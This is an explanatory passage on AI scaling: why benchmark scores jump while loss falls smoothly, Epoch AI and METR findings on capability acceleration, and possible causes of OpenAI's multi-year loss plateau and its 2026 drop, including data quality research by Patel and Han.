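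Scores can also stall or jump while loss falls smoothly. If a task takes 100 steps and a single mistake spoils the result, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, completes 0.003% of such tasks. At 99% per step it completes 37%, and at 99.9% it completes 90%. As accuracy per step improves, the score stays near zero for a long time, rises steeply and then levels off near 100%. OpenAI reports that its models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76 and expects further new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

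Improvements in loss and capability have sped up at different times. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that three of four measures of capability accelerated when reasoning models arrived in 2024, while the loss of OpenAI's models was almost flat. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models on those three measures, which mainly cover mathematics and programming. The fourth, which allows a model only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, did not accelerate.

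In 2026, conversely, OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but neither the ECI nor METR's own index changed pace then. In a research note that Techkoll summarises, three METR researchers suggest, as a possible explanation, that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as a longer chain of reasoning. Progress in this skill can raise scores while the base model hardly changes, and OpenAI's models may have relied on this skill and on better base models in different proportions over time.

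### Did training problems cause the slow years?

OpenAI has published nothing showing that optimisation difficulties held its models back between 2023 and 2025. It has not released training curves for networks of different sizes, or results from learning-rate searches or repeated runs. Without these, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI trained a large network badly, trained one well on too little text, or chose not to build one.

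gw's account comes closest to blaming training, since it has OpenAI "solving pretraining issues" before the 2026 models. This is conjecture, and the phrase could cover a badly scaled learning rate, numerical faults, poor data or unreliable hardware. GPT-4.5's apparent shortfall against the Chinchilla formula is just as ambiguous.

Training settings can also raise the measured loss without making the finished model worse. Kaplan warns that if regulators or companies set a minimum loss, developers could stay above it by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining or by adding a second training objective. Even without a limit, such a change between two models would shift the curve and could look like a change in training quality.

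Other explanations have more support. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI moved spending to post-training for GPT-5 because the returns were better. The shortage of text that Sutskever described would also have slowed progress, because when the amount of data is fixed, adding parameters to a model brings its loss closer to a floor.

Data quality may have mattered more than either. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of published training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient. Newer recipes, including better architectures, optimisers, starting weights and learning-rate schedules, made it 3.7 times as efficient. The largest runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of 10^26, so they would miss any recipe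 benefits that appear only at scale. Newer optimisers, such as Muon, lower the loss of language models only slightly, so a better optimiser alone is unlikely to have caused the 2026 drop.

That fall rules out a permanent floor near a loss of 0.9, where OpenAI's models had stayed for most of three years. It doesn't show whether the models that got below 0.9 were larger. Either company could answer that by publishing the parameter counts and losses of a family of models of different sizes, trained with the same recipe on the same data.
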